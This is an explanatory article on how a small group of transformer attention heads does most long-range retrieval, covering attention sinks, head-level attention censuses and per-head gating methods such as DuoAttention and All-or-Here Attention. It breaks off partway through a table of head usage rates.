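# Why a few attention heads do most of a transformer's long-range retrieval, and how to establish it for a given model

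## Attention heads, local reading and global retrieval

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, most often text, and in which each position can draw information directly from other positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some form of it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. A large model has hundreds or thousands of them, with several working in parallel in each layer, and training determines what each one does. Some read the word just before the current one, while others can find a name that last appeared many pages earlier. How the heads divide this work affects how much computation a long document requires and where to look when a model misses something in it.

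### The running state

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Vaswani and colleagues' English–German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention heads move information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

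Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at a token is a running total of everything the layers below have contributed. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream and treat it as a channel that carries information between layers. They also show that the heads in a layer operate independently and that their outputs add up. It therefore makes sense to talk about a single head's contribution, and to subtract it and see what happens. A head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands.

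### One head, step by step

Suppose the model is processing token number *i*. A head multiplies the running state of that token by a learned matrix to get a query, qᵢ, which encodes what the head is looking for. Two further matrices turn the running state of every token *j* into a key, kⱼ, against which the head compares queries, and a value, vⱼ, which is the content on offer. The score of token *j* is the dot product of query and key, divided by √d, where d is the number of dimensions in a key. (Without the division, scores would grow with d and training would stall, because the next step becomes almost flat for very large scores.) The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

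aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

The sum runs only over tokens 1 to *i*, because a model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens. The weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to one. The head takes the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, multiplies it by a fourth learned matrix, the output matrix, and adds the product to the running state of token *i*. Without the output matrix, the computation for all tokens at once is usually written as Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

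Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head attends to, while the value and output matrices determine what information it moves from those positions and how that information affects the destination. A plot of attention weights shows only the query-key part.

In this example, the text is an opening marker followed by "Mara called and she", and the model is processing "she", the fifth token. Head A attends to the previous token, and head B attends to the person a pronoun refers to. The scores are invented, and the weights are calculated from them.

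| Token | Head A: score | Head A: weight | Head B: score | Head B: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opening marker | 1 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.05 |
| Mara | 0 | 0.02 | 6 | 0.95 |
| called | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.00 |
| and | 4 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.00 |
| she | 1 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 |

Head A writes mostly the value of "and" into the state at "she", while head B writes mostly the value of "Mara", so later layers can use the fact that "she" is Mara. Head A would do the same in a text of any length because it always reads the previous token. Head B matches on content, so if three thousand tokens separated the name from the pronoun, it would need to reach across all of them. Global retrieval means fetching information in this way from a token far outside the recent text, wherever it is in the context. (Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it, are the best-known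 heads that match on content.) A head like A, which reads almost only the most recent tokens, is called a local head or, in some papers, a streaming head.

### When there is nothing to fetch

If the text is instead "Rain fell and she", head B has no person to attend to, but its weights must still add up to one. With a score of 3 for the opening marker and 0 for everything else, the marker gets 0.83 of the weight and the other four tokens share the remaining 0.17. If the marker's value vector is close to zero, the head adds very little to the running state, which is about the best outcome when there is no person to retrieve.

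*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for a token, usually the first, that a head attends to when it has nothing to fetch. The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 405B, almost 80 percent of all attention goes to the opening marker. The paper also examines a head in Google's Gemma 7B that fires when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker. In the sequence plotted, the marker had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest, so the head often gave the most weight to the token with the least content.

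Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax models need a sink to solve at least one kind of task accurately, however they are trained. The task is to output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. A single-layer softmax model that does this accurately must put nearly all its attention weight on the first token at every position without a trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer must do so at some such position. Attention whose weights need not sum to one can solve the same task without a sink. Consistent with this, *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found no sinks in trained language models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalisation.

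Researchers disagree about whether the sink is idle. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts work that treats it as a null position with work that treats it as a staging area, where the model stores information for later. A result from Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, favours the null reading, at least in the two layers tested. Taking the weight that heads of the open model Mistral-7B place on sinks and spreading it evenly over the latest 64 tokens did more damage in both layers than switching the head off. Whatever the sink's purpose, weight on it is poor evidence of retrieval, and because the sink is at the start of the text, a naive count would record that weight as the most distant reading of all.

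### Windows, caches and positions

A sliding window restricts a head to the latest w tokens, including the current one. With w = 2 in the "Mara" example, head A barely changes: "and" gets 0.95 and "she" 0.05. Head B loses access to both the name and the marker, and splits its weight evenly between two irrelevant tokens. Whole models fail in much the same way. When Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B over a 65,000-token book with only the latest 1,024 tokens in view, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text; lower is better) was 5,158. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 in view, it was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. An experiment that confines heads to a window and drops the sink can therefore severely damage a model's predictions without showing anything about retrieval.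 A window also doesn't block all distant information, because a token inside it may already have absorbed some from further back in a lower layer, though this indirect route takes more steps.

People limit attention heads to a window of recent tokens in order to shrink the key-value cache. The keys and values of past tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them. But it must reread the cache for every new token, and the cache grows with the context. When a head needs only the tokens in its window, the system can discard most of that head's cache. If the head later needs an older token, that token's key and value are no longer available.

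Most current models also shrink the cache by sharing keys and values between query heads. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced grouped-query attention, in which several query heads use one set of keys and values. A version of Google's T5 model with eight such sets averaged 47.1 on the paper's language tasks, against 47.2 for the original, and took 0.28 seconds per sample instead of 1.51. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) gives typical proportions of 32 query heads to 8 sets per layer in a model built on Llama 3, and 28 to 4 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Heads in a group keep their own queries, so one can attend locally while another attends to distant tokens, but the cache must then hold the distant keys for both. "Head" in this literature can mean a query head or a whole group, so a percentage of heads is hard to interpret without knowing which is meant.

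Nothing described so far gives a head information about how far away a token is. Rotary position encoding, the most common way to supply it, splits each query and key into pairs of dimensions and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on their positions only through the difference between them. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard setting, in which the fastest pair turns by one radian per token and comes full circle in about six tokens, while the slowest takes roughly 63,000. A head can therefore use the fast pairs to distinguish neighbouring tokens, while the slow pairs hardly change over a few hundred tokens. In Gemma 7B, the previous-token heads relied on the fast pairs, and the slow pairs seemed to carry content.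 The same paper proves that for any query and any distance, there is a key that makes the attention weight peak at exactly that distance. Heads therefore learn to read locally, and rotary encoding does not force attention to fade with distance, although it is often said to.

### The finding, and three ways to read it

In a trained transformer, a small group of heads does most of the global retrieval. Most of the other heads work on nearby text.

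*Learning When Not to Attend Globally* (Luo, Zhang and Yan, 2025) lets each head choose between a window and the full context, and calls the few heads that do most of the long-range retrieval "heavy hitters". In the earlier *H2O* (2023), a method for shrinking the key-value cache, the same term refers to tokens that receive a great deal of attention. Attention concentrated on a few tokens does not imply that a few heads do most of the retrieval, or vice versa.

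"Does most of the retrieval" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a few heads account for most of the attention weight on distant tokens, summed over all heads and many texts. It may mean that these heads use the full context most often when each head can use either the full context or a local window. Or it may mean that removing these heads destroys the model's ability to answer from distant text, while removing an equal number of other heads does not. In each case, concentration is how small a share of heads accounts for a given share of the weight, the use or the effect.

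It would be convenient if the three always picked out the same heads. There are good reasons to expect that they sometimes will not. Weight can be spread widely while useful fetching is narrow, and Oskin found something close to this in Mistral-7B. With sinks set aside, 490 of the model's 1,024 heads gave more of their weight to content at least 65 tokens back than to any other kind of target. Yet the distant reading that helped to predict the next token came from a few copying heads. Of the sixteen that Oskin selected, thirteen came up again on a separate half of the test novels, all of them in layers 15 to 22. (These texts were only 2,048 tokens long, so "distant" here is a modest distance.)

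Frequent use does not show that the model needs a head, either. Two heads may attend to the same distant token and do the same job, so removing one may barely affect performance. A head can also matter a great deal even though it is rarely active. Ran-Milo reproduces an example from earlier work of a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on computer code but whose attention collapses onto the sink on Wikipedia text. A survey run on encyclopedia articles would classify this head as idle, and removing it on that basis might harm the model's performance on code.

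Each meaning of the claim therefore needs its own test. Attention maps can show which heads put weight on distant tokens. Choosing between a local window and the full context for each head can show which heads use those tokens. Only ablation, which zeroes a head's contribution or replaces it with its average, can show what the model loses without that head.

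## Measuring where each head's attention goes

Recording attention weights is the easiest way to look for heads that attend far back. It needs no retraining or special test, because every head computes a full set of weights for every token it processes. The investigator runs the model on ordinary text, removes the weight on attention sinks, and sorts the rest by the attended token's distance and type.

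### Weight by distance

Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, reduce each head to one number, which they call distance-conditioned attention mass. They adapted it from work by Clark and colleagues in 2019 on BERT, an older language model. For each distance d, they add up the weight that the head places on the token exactly d positions back, over every query i in every text:

M(d) = Σᵢ a(i, i − d)

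Dividing by the total gives the share of the head's weight at that distance, p(d) = M(d) / Σᵤ M(u). The score is the share inside a window of W tokens:

s = p(0) + p(1) + … + p(W − 1)

A head with s close to one is local. Ghaddar and colleagues set W to 1,024.

With W = 2, head A in the "Mara called and she" example has 0.92 of its weight on the current and previous tokens, while head B has almost none there. In "Rain fell and she", head B has only 0.08 of its weight on those two tokens, because most of it is on the opening marker. This measure therefore counts head B as reading far back in both sentences, although it fetched something only in the first. Excluding the marker fixes this, because head B then has only 0.17 of its weight left in the second sentence, half of it inside the window, and that adds little to a total over many texts.

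The formula in *BOSCH* does not exclude attention sinks. The score was also a poor guide to which heads can do without distant text. When attention was limited to a window in the half of Qwen3-1.7B's heads that scored as most local, the model's average on tests of finding facts hidden in long texts fell from 92.7 to 12.3.

An average can also give two very different heads the same score. A head that puts all its weight on nearby text for half of its queries and all of it on distant text for the other half gets s = 0.5, as does a head that always splits its weight evenly. *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the measure to one query at a time. Its window holds 128 tokens, made up of the first 16 in the text, included as sinks, and the latest 112. A head counts as local for a query if at least 60 percent of its weight falls on those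 tokens. Some heads were local on more than 95 percent of queries, some on fewer than half, and others fell in between. Donhauser and colleagues could confine up to 60 percent of heads to the window without hurting results on long-context tasks when they used a fixed list of heads, and up to 90 percent when they chose the heads separately for each query. So perhaps a tenth of the heads need distant text for any one query, but these come from a larger group and vary by query.

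Counting sinks as local suits that purpose, since the question is whether the window plus the sinks can replace the full context. It works less well for surveying retrieval. A head with 70 percent of its attention weight on a sink and 30 percent on a distant name counts as local, but if the sink's value vector is close to zero, nearly all of the head's output comes from the name.

*Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses the attention-weighted average distance between query and key. Diffusion language models fill in blanks (masked tokens) throughout a text rather than writing from left to right. Pruning the quarter of heads with the greatest average distance in each block hurt accuracy much more than pruning the quarter with the smallest, and the gap widened as the evidence moved further from the blank. However, a little attention to very distant tokens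 can skew the average. One percent of a head's weight on a token 10,000 positions back contributes as much as all of its weight on a token 100 positions back.

### A census of Mistral-7B

Oskin's November 2026 census sorts the attention weight of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by kind of target as well as by distance. It used 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each from four novels, with 102,400 queries in all. Oskin defined sinks as the opening marker, the first 64 positions, every line break, and any token that received more than 5 percent of a passage's total weight. Oskin sorted the rest of the weight into twelve categories, which the paper calls operations, plus a remainder for distant function tokens such as commas and articles.

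| Where the weight lands | Share of non-sink weight |
|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content tokens 65 or more back | 18.4% |
| The token after the last occurrence of the current token | 1.7% |
| The same, matched on a mid-layer state instead of the token | 1.7% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
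| The start of a sentence or paragraph | 2.5% |
| Numbers and formatting | 3.2% |
| The matching quotation mark or bracket | 0.1% |
| Remainder: function tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% |

Sinks received 59.8 percent of all attention weight. Their share was 84 percent in layer 2 and between 35 and 39 percent in layers 0 and 13. Of the remaining weight, 52.5 percent fell in the first five rows of the table, all within 64 tokens, and 18.4 percent went to distant content. The distant share was 18 or 19 percent in every group of layers, so there is no evidence in these weights that distant reading is concentrated in a particular part of the model.

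Distant content was the largest category for 490 heads, nearly half the model, followed by the previous token for 214, the band from 17 to 64 tokens back for 208, and the current token for 69. These counts exaggerate how much of the model reads far back. For the median head, the largest category held only 23 percent of its non-sink weight. Nearby text is also split into five categories, while distant content has only one. A head with 25 percent of its weight on distant content and 12 percent in each of the five nearby categories would count among the 490, even though it gives 60 percent to nearby text. When Oskin merged the categories into four families, 191 heads were almost purely local, and 674 mixed local reading with distant content and distant function tokens.

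Distant tokens also far outnumber near ones. For a query at token 1,500, about 95 percent of the tokens after the first 64 are at least 65 positions back. A head that spread its non-sink weight evenly would put nearly all of it on these distant tokens.

### The limit on concentration

The 323 heads with the most non-sink weight, out of 1,024, hold half of the total. That is almost a third of the heads, too many to call a small group. But any model with this much non-sink weight would show a large group on this measure, whatever its heads were doing.

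The reason is that softmax gives each head exactly one unit of weight to distribute per query. Together, 1,024 heads distribute 1,024 units. Sinks take 0.598 of that, which leaves 0.402 × 1,024, or about 412 units. No head can hold more than one unit, so half of the 412 needs at least 206 heads, even if those heads never put any weight on a sink. If every head held the same amount, half would need 512. The same reasoning gives limits for larger shares:

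| Share of non-sink weight | Fewest heads possible | Heads in the census | Heads if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 206 | 323 | 512 |
| 80% | 330 | 619 | 820 |
| 95% | 392 | 860 | 973 |

Measured by the number of heads needed to hold half of its off-sink weight, Mistral-7B is a little over 60 percent of the way from a perfectly even spread to the most concentrated arrangement possible. In general, if a model has N heads and a fraction f of its weight is off the sinks, holding a share q of that weight takes at least q × f × N heads. This minimum falls as the sinks take more of the weight.

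The count of 323 also covers all non-sink weight, more than half of which is local. Distant content makes up 18.4 percent of the 412 units, or about 76, so in principle 38 heads could hold half of it. The real number is probably much larger, because distant content was the largest category for 490 heads and had almost the same share at every depth.

### Sixteen reader heads

To find out which distant reading is useful, Oskin turned attention into rules for predicting the next token. The most successful rule uses the heads' attention to pick an earlier occurrence of the current token, then predicts the token that followed it. If the current token is "the" and the heads attend to the "the" in "the coach" 200 tokens back, the rule predicts "coach". Oskin added each rule to a fixed forecaster that used only the words of the text, and measured how much more often the combination matched Mistral-7B's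 top prediction than the forecaster alone did.

Oskin selected sixteen "reader heads" on one half of the novels and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The controls copy in the same way but choose the earlier occurrence differently. Gains are in percentage points:

| How the rule chooses the earlier occurrence | Gain | Gain with halves swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Attention of the 16 reader heads | +1.56 | +1.60 |
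| Attention of all 1,024 heads, summed without sinks | +0.77 | +0.38 |
| The latest occurrence | +0.59 | +0.74 |
| An occurrence at random | +0.30 | +0.49 |
| The occurrence with the most frequent next token | +0.16 | +0.62 |

The second row is the best evidence here that useful long-range attention is concentrated in a few heads. Adding the attention of the other 1,008 heads, which hold most of the attention weight, cut the gain by at least half, so they mostly add noise for this purpose.

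Some of the gain does not require attention, since four rules that use only the text, such as picking the occurrence with the longest run of matching tokens before it, gained between 0.83 and 0.96 points. The reader heads added another 0.90 and 0.94 points on top of the best of these rules. When the heads were right and the longest-run rule was wrong, about four in five of the occurrences the heads chose had no matching token before them. These occurrences typically came from the same scene or concerned the same person. In one example, the heads completed "said the" from a mention of a sergeant hundreds of tokens earlier.

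Thirteen of the sixteen heads came up on both halves. Two random draws of sixteen from 1,024 heads would share 0.25 heads on average, so chance cannot explain the overlap.

Rules built from other kinds of attention did much worse. Those using the current token, the previous token or the tokens 9 to 16 back gained at most 0.08 points. Those using distant function tokens gained 0.14 and 0.06, even though these tokens held 17.3 percent of the non-sink weight. Heads that read nearby text still help build up the state of the current token, which a rule that can only copy a word would miss.

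Oskin chose the group size of sixteen, so it does not estimate how many heads read usefully. Of all 1,024 heads, the 40 whose attention best predicted the next token all did so by this kind of copying, and 37 of them were in layers 15–22 or 25–31. Oskin did not ablate any heads in the census, either. The reader heads' attention predicts what the model will write, which is good evidence that the model uses that attention, but not that it depends on these particular heads.

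### Whether a head has one job

Almost none of the heads in the census did only one thing, although terms such as "reader head" and "local head" suggest that each does. Oskin classed 1,005 of the 1,024 heads as diffuse, meaning that no single operation dominated their non-sink weight, and only one as nearly pure.

However, a head can look diffuse even when it follows a single rule. Head B always attends to the person a pronoun refers to, who may be three tokens back or three hundred. Classifying its attention by distance would split this one rule across several categories. To tell whether a head follows one rule or several, we need to look at what it matches and what it copies.

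In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) did this for individual heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. They used a tool of the same name, built at Anthropic, that shows how a head behaves across a broad sample of text. They conclude that a head's behaviour on the full range of text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

Luger and colleagues describe a head in an early layer that earlier work had linked to tracking line width, because it attends from a line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends from "ability" to "interpret" when the tokenizer has split "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in the year 1776. When they plotted the head's query, key and output vectors, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. This description was still incomplete, since among years the head attended strongly only for those from 1000 to 1986.

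Another head was known for picking out the right option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the ordinary text examples on which it was most active was a multiple-choice question. It appeared to do something more general, finding content that the model had marked as relevant and copying it. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this is a single behaviour, though they are not fully convinced.

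A third head, which attends between places that don't belong together, poses a problem for any survey of attention weights. In 98 percent of 185 made-up sentences that listed five cities as being in one country, including one that wasn't, the country's name attended most to the foreign city. In a real text about a trip to Zambia, though, the same head put 0.87 of its weight from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia into that "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell to 0.08. A survey would count this as attention to a function word, and would measure the distance to "a" instead of to the name that supplied the information. This could explain some of the weight that Oskin found on distant function tokens, although that weight did little for next-token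 prediction.

Heads that do several things seem to be common in smaller models too. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined GPT-2 small with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's internal vectors into more interpretable features. The ten features most strongly associated with a head were all closely related for only 14 of the model's 144 heads, which suggests that about 90 percent of the heads do at least two different things. The estimate is rough because features that look unrelated may be related at a more abstract level.

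A head that retrieves distant text may do other work as well, so removing it could damage more than retrieval. Luger and colleagues also point out that heads which often attend over long distances have been studied less than others.

### Inactive heads

On any given text, some heads contribute almost nothing. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve scores for detecting these heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. For each input, the researchers zeroed the output of the heads that a score flagged, then measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Using the best score for each model, they could zero an average of 12.18 percent of heads and keep accuracy within 1 percent of the original, compared with only 4.61 percent using the most familiar score, the average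 attention weight on the first token.

The score that worked best in most models was the average length of the head's output vector, divided by the average for its layer. It measures inactivity more directly than attention weight does. A head may spread its weight over several tokens whose value vectors are all close to zero, and so write almost nothing even though the first token gets little of its attention. Another head may put most of its weight on the first token and still write something important with the rest.

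The weight on the first token also varied a lot between datasets. To flag 15 percent of heads in one OLMo-2 model, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The flagged heads were mostly in later layers on MMLU, while many were in early layers on PIQA. The threshold for output length changed little, from 0.457 to 0.435.

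Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) make a better case for first-token weight in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. In Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, removing any one head with a very high weight on the opening marker had almost no effect on MMLU. Permanently removing the 12.5 percent of Gemma-3-4B's heads with the highest weight lowered its average on eight tests only from 0.648 to 0.641. But removing 25 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's heads lowered its MMLU score from 0.653 to 0.524 and raised its perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55. Their method usually preserved accuracy better than pruning by the size of weights and activations. Their main comparison did not include output length, so it doesn't contradict the finding that output length is the better signal.

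Whether a head is inactive also depends on the text. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), zeroing the Llama 2 7B head described earlier made predictions significantly worse on computer code but hardly changed them on Wikipedia. Short multiple-choice questions contain little distant text to retrieve, so a survey on MMLU could easily class as inactive some of the heads that matter most on long documents.

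### Common errors

Leaving attention sinks in the measurement is the most damaging mistake. Counting every sink in Oskin's census as distant would have put the distant share of all attention weight at about 74 percent. The actual share on distant content was about 7 percent.

Removing the first token is not always enough. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes other tokens that become sinks partway through some models. These secondary sinks are weak or absent in small base models and become more prominent after further training on large amounts of mathematics. Punctuation can also act as a sink, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) suggests looking for tokens that combine high attention weight with a short value vector. Removing too many tokens can discard ordinary reading along with the sinks. Oskin's census may have done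 this by excluding every line break, since only the first one had the very large internal vector typical of a sink.

Short texts inflate the share of attention counted as local. A query with fewer than W tokens before it cannot attend outside the window, so in a 2,048-token text with W = 1,024, half of all queries count as entirely local whatever the head does. Nor can we use a short text to measure what a head does at greater distances. Mistral-7B's context window is 32,768 tokens, sixteen times the length of Oskin's passages, and Oskin notes that both the share of weight on sinks and the distant-content category depend on passage length. In a separate test with a fact planted far back in a long context, attention to the fact peaked at layer 15, which also contains one of the thirteen stable reader heads, but Oskin did not check whether the same heads were responsible for both results.

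Researchers also define "far" differently. A token 300 positions back is local under the window used in *BOSCH* but distant in Oskin's table. The reader heads sometimes operated at close range even by Oskin's definition. In the cases where they beat the longest-run rule, the median distance to the occurrence they chose was 72 tokens in one half of the novels and 127 in the other. Reporting the full distribution p(d), from queries late in a long document, would let people apply their own cut-off.

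## Letting each head choose between nearby text and the full context

Attention weights show where a head attends, but not whether the model would predict worse if that head were limited to nearby text. A second procedure tests this during training. It gives each head a switch between a window of recent tokens and the full context, penalizes use of the full context, and counts how often the switch still selects it. If a head's switch often selects the full context despite the penalty, the full context is probably useful to that head.

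### Learned attention spans

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, let each head learn how far back it could read. Their models predicted text one character at a time, and each head had its own span, z. Before normalising the attention weights, the model multiplied the weight on a character x positions back by a mask:

m(x) = min(1, max(0, (R + z − x) / R))

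With R = 32, the mask is one up to distance z and falls to zero over the next 32 characters. The training loss included a penalty proportional to the sum of the spans, so a head kept a long span only if the span improved predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

In a model with 12 layers of eight heads and a maximum span of 8,192 characters, the average span was 314. The model still predicted better than an earlier one of similar size with a fixed span of 512 (1.11 bits per character against 1.18; lower is better). In a version with a maximum of 4,096, every head in the lowest five layers had the shortest possible span, while a few heads in higher layers had spans of several thousand characters.

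But the method may miss some useful long spans, because every span starts at zero and changing z affects only the 32 characters where the mask slopes. A head with a span of 100 gets no direct signal that a name 3,000 characters back would help, so its span has to grow through the text in between. The penalty can also keep spans short. With the 8,192 limit, Sukhbaatar and colleagues cut it to a quarter of its usual strength because spans were not growing past 4,000.

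They also tried computing each head's span from the current input. With a limit of 1,024 characters, this version predicted equally well, but its average span was 149 characters instead of 123.

### One gate per head

Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DuoAttention*, apply the idea to a model that has already been trained. Each key-value head (one set of keys and values, which several query heads may share) gets a gate α between 0 and 1 that mixes two outputs:

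output = α × full attention + (1 − α) × attention to sinks and recent tokens

All gates start at 1, and the model's own weights stay fixed. The training texts are long book passages with ten random 32-word sequences (passkeys) inserted. The model has to repeat the passkeys at the end. The loss is the squared difference between the final states of the gated and original models, counted only on the passkey tokens, plus 0.05 times the sum of the gates. This second term pushes every gate towards zero, so only the heads that matter for repeating the passkeys keep high values. Training takes 2,000 steps, or several hours on eight GPUs.

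Afterwards, heads with gates above a threshold keep the full context, and the rest keep only the sinks and recent tokens. Xiao and colleagues kept the full context for 25 percent of heads in a version of Llama-2-7B and 50 percent in a version of Llama-3-8B. Both models stayed close to their original accuracy on a needle test, which hides a short fact in a long irrelevant text, and on most tasks in LongBench, a collection of long-document tests. With half the heads of Llama-3-70B at full context, accuracy fell from 79.38 to 79.35 percent on MMLU and from 47.85 to 47.09 percent on MBPP, a test of short Python programs. The method reduced memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 in Llama-2-7B and 1.67 in Llama-3-8B.

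The researchers use the gates to rank the heads and then choose where to cut the ranking, so the 25 and 50 percent are not estimates of how many heads retrieve. In Llama-2-7B every query head has its own keys and values, so the 25 percent counts individual query heads. In Llama-3-8B four query heads share a set, so the 50 percent counts groups of four. If only one query head in each retained group needed distant text, those heads would make up an eighth of the model's query heads.

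The ranking itself depends on the training signal. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Cache Me If You Can*, compared DuoAttention with their own method, PruLong, which trains the gates on next-token prediction and treats each gate as fully open or fully closed during training. They confined 70 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sinks and recent tokens, without changing the model's weights, and tested how well it recalled facts from long texts:

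| How the researchers chose the heads | Recall score |
|---|---|
| Original model, no heads confined | 95.2 |
| PruLong, trained on natural long documents | 91.4 |
| PruLong, trained on passkeys | 65.2 |
| DuoAttention, trained on passkeys | 49.2 |
| DuoAttention, trained on natural long documents | 38.6 |
| PruLong, trained on synthetic long-context instructions | 21.6 |

The model and the number of confined heads were the same in every row but the first, so the differences come from which heads each procedure picked. The list that scored best on recall did not score best on every task. On a travel-planning task, DuoAttention trained on natural documents scored 43 and PruLong 38, both well below the original model's 55.

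Ghaddar and colleagues report that a head's local or global behaviour can change once other heads are confined to a window. They also report that their search selected a substantially different set of heads when the share of heads it had to confine changed. A ranking made for one share can therefore be a poor guide for another.

### A switch for every head and token

A DuoAttention gate has one setting for all text, although a head may need distant text for some tokens and not for others. All-or-Here Attention, which Luo and colleagues introduced in December 2025, sets the gate separately for every token.

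Each layer has a small router with one learned vector rⱼ for each head *j*. For token *i*, the router takes the dot product of this vector with the token's running state xᵢ and applies the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

sᵢⱼ = σ(xᵢ · rⱼ)

If the score sᵢⱼ is above 0.5, the switch gᵢⱼ is 1 and the head uses the full context. Otherwise gᵢⱼ is 0 and the head uses only the latest w tokens.

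The router sets the switch before the head has compared its query with any key. In the "Mara called and she" example, head B's router could learn to open the switch for pronouns. But it could use the name's being outside the window as a signal only if a lower layer had already written that information into the state of "she". The full context also includes the window, so head B may open its switch and then attend to a name three tokens back. Full-attention usage, the share of token-and-head decisions in which the switch opens, can therefore include attention to nearby text as well as distant text.

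Training a switch that is either on or off requires a workaround. A tiny change in s almost never changes g, so the slope that training would normally follow is zero. Luo and colleagues use the straight-through estimator, which keeps the on-off switch when the model makes a prediction but treats g as if it changed one for one with s when training adjusts the weights. The loss is the usual next-token loss plus a penalty on the average router score over all layers, tokens and heads:

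L = L(next token) + λ × average of s

The main experiments use λ = 0.0003.

Luo and colleagues started from OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, in a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained the routers and the model's weights together for one pass through Tulu-v3, a collection of instructions and responses. The starting model had already been fine-tuned on it, so no new kind of data could affect the result. They trained a separate model for each window size and tested all of them on six benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), CSQA (commonsense questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), MBPP and MultiNews (summarising news articles).

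| Window, in tokens | Full-attention usage | Share of original score retained | Share retained without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 52.7% | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 92.2% | 89.4% |
| 64 | 28.1% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| 128 | 11.6% | 100.9% | 98.9% |
| 256 | 6.7% | 102.5% | 99.1% |

The last column is recalculated from the published scores. With a window of 256 tokens, the heads used the full context for only 6.7 percent of decisions, with almost no loss of accuracy.

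How often the model used the full context also varied with the task. With a window of 128, it did so for 17 percent of decisions when counting from 101 to 200, and for 39 percent when summarising an article about a malaria vaccine in one sentence.

Luo and colleagues say heads use full-context attention less as the window grows because long-range dependencies are rare in language. The design of the benchmarks probably contributes too. An average MMLU prompt has 755 tokens and contains six questions, five of them worked examples, so each question is about 126 tokens long. A window of 128 is just large enough to hold the question the model has to answer. Usage on MMLU fell from 34.4 percent with a window of 64 to 11.2 percent with a window of 128. MultiNews prompts average 2,196 tokens and contain no worked examples, and usage on them fell only from 22.5 to 14.4 percent.

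### The heavy hitters

Low average usage alone doesn't show whether a few heads do most of the retrieval, because an average of 6.7 percent could mean that every head uses the full context for 6.7 percent of tokens, or that 6.7 percent of heads use it for every token and the rest never do. Luo and colleagues distinguished these cases by ranking all the heads by how often they use the full context. Usage drops steeply after a small group at the top, the heavy-hitter heads, which account for most of the full-context use. The paper does not give the group's size or exact share, so the concentration is hard to compare with that in other models.

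It does report the average gap between uses of the full context for three heads. A gap of two tokens means that the head uses the full context for half of all tokens, so dividing one by the gap gives the rate:

| Head | MMLU | HellaSwag | CSQA | GSM8K | MBPP | MultiNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, head 2 | 90% | 87% | 89% | 92% | 93% | 96% |
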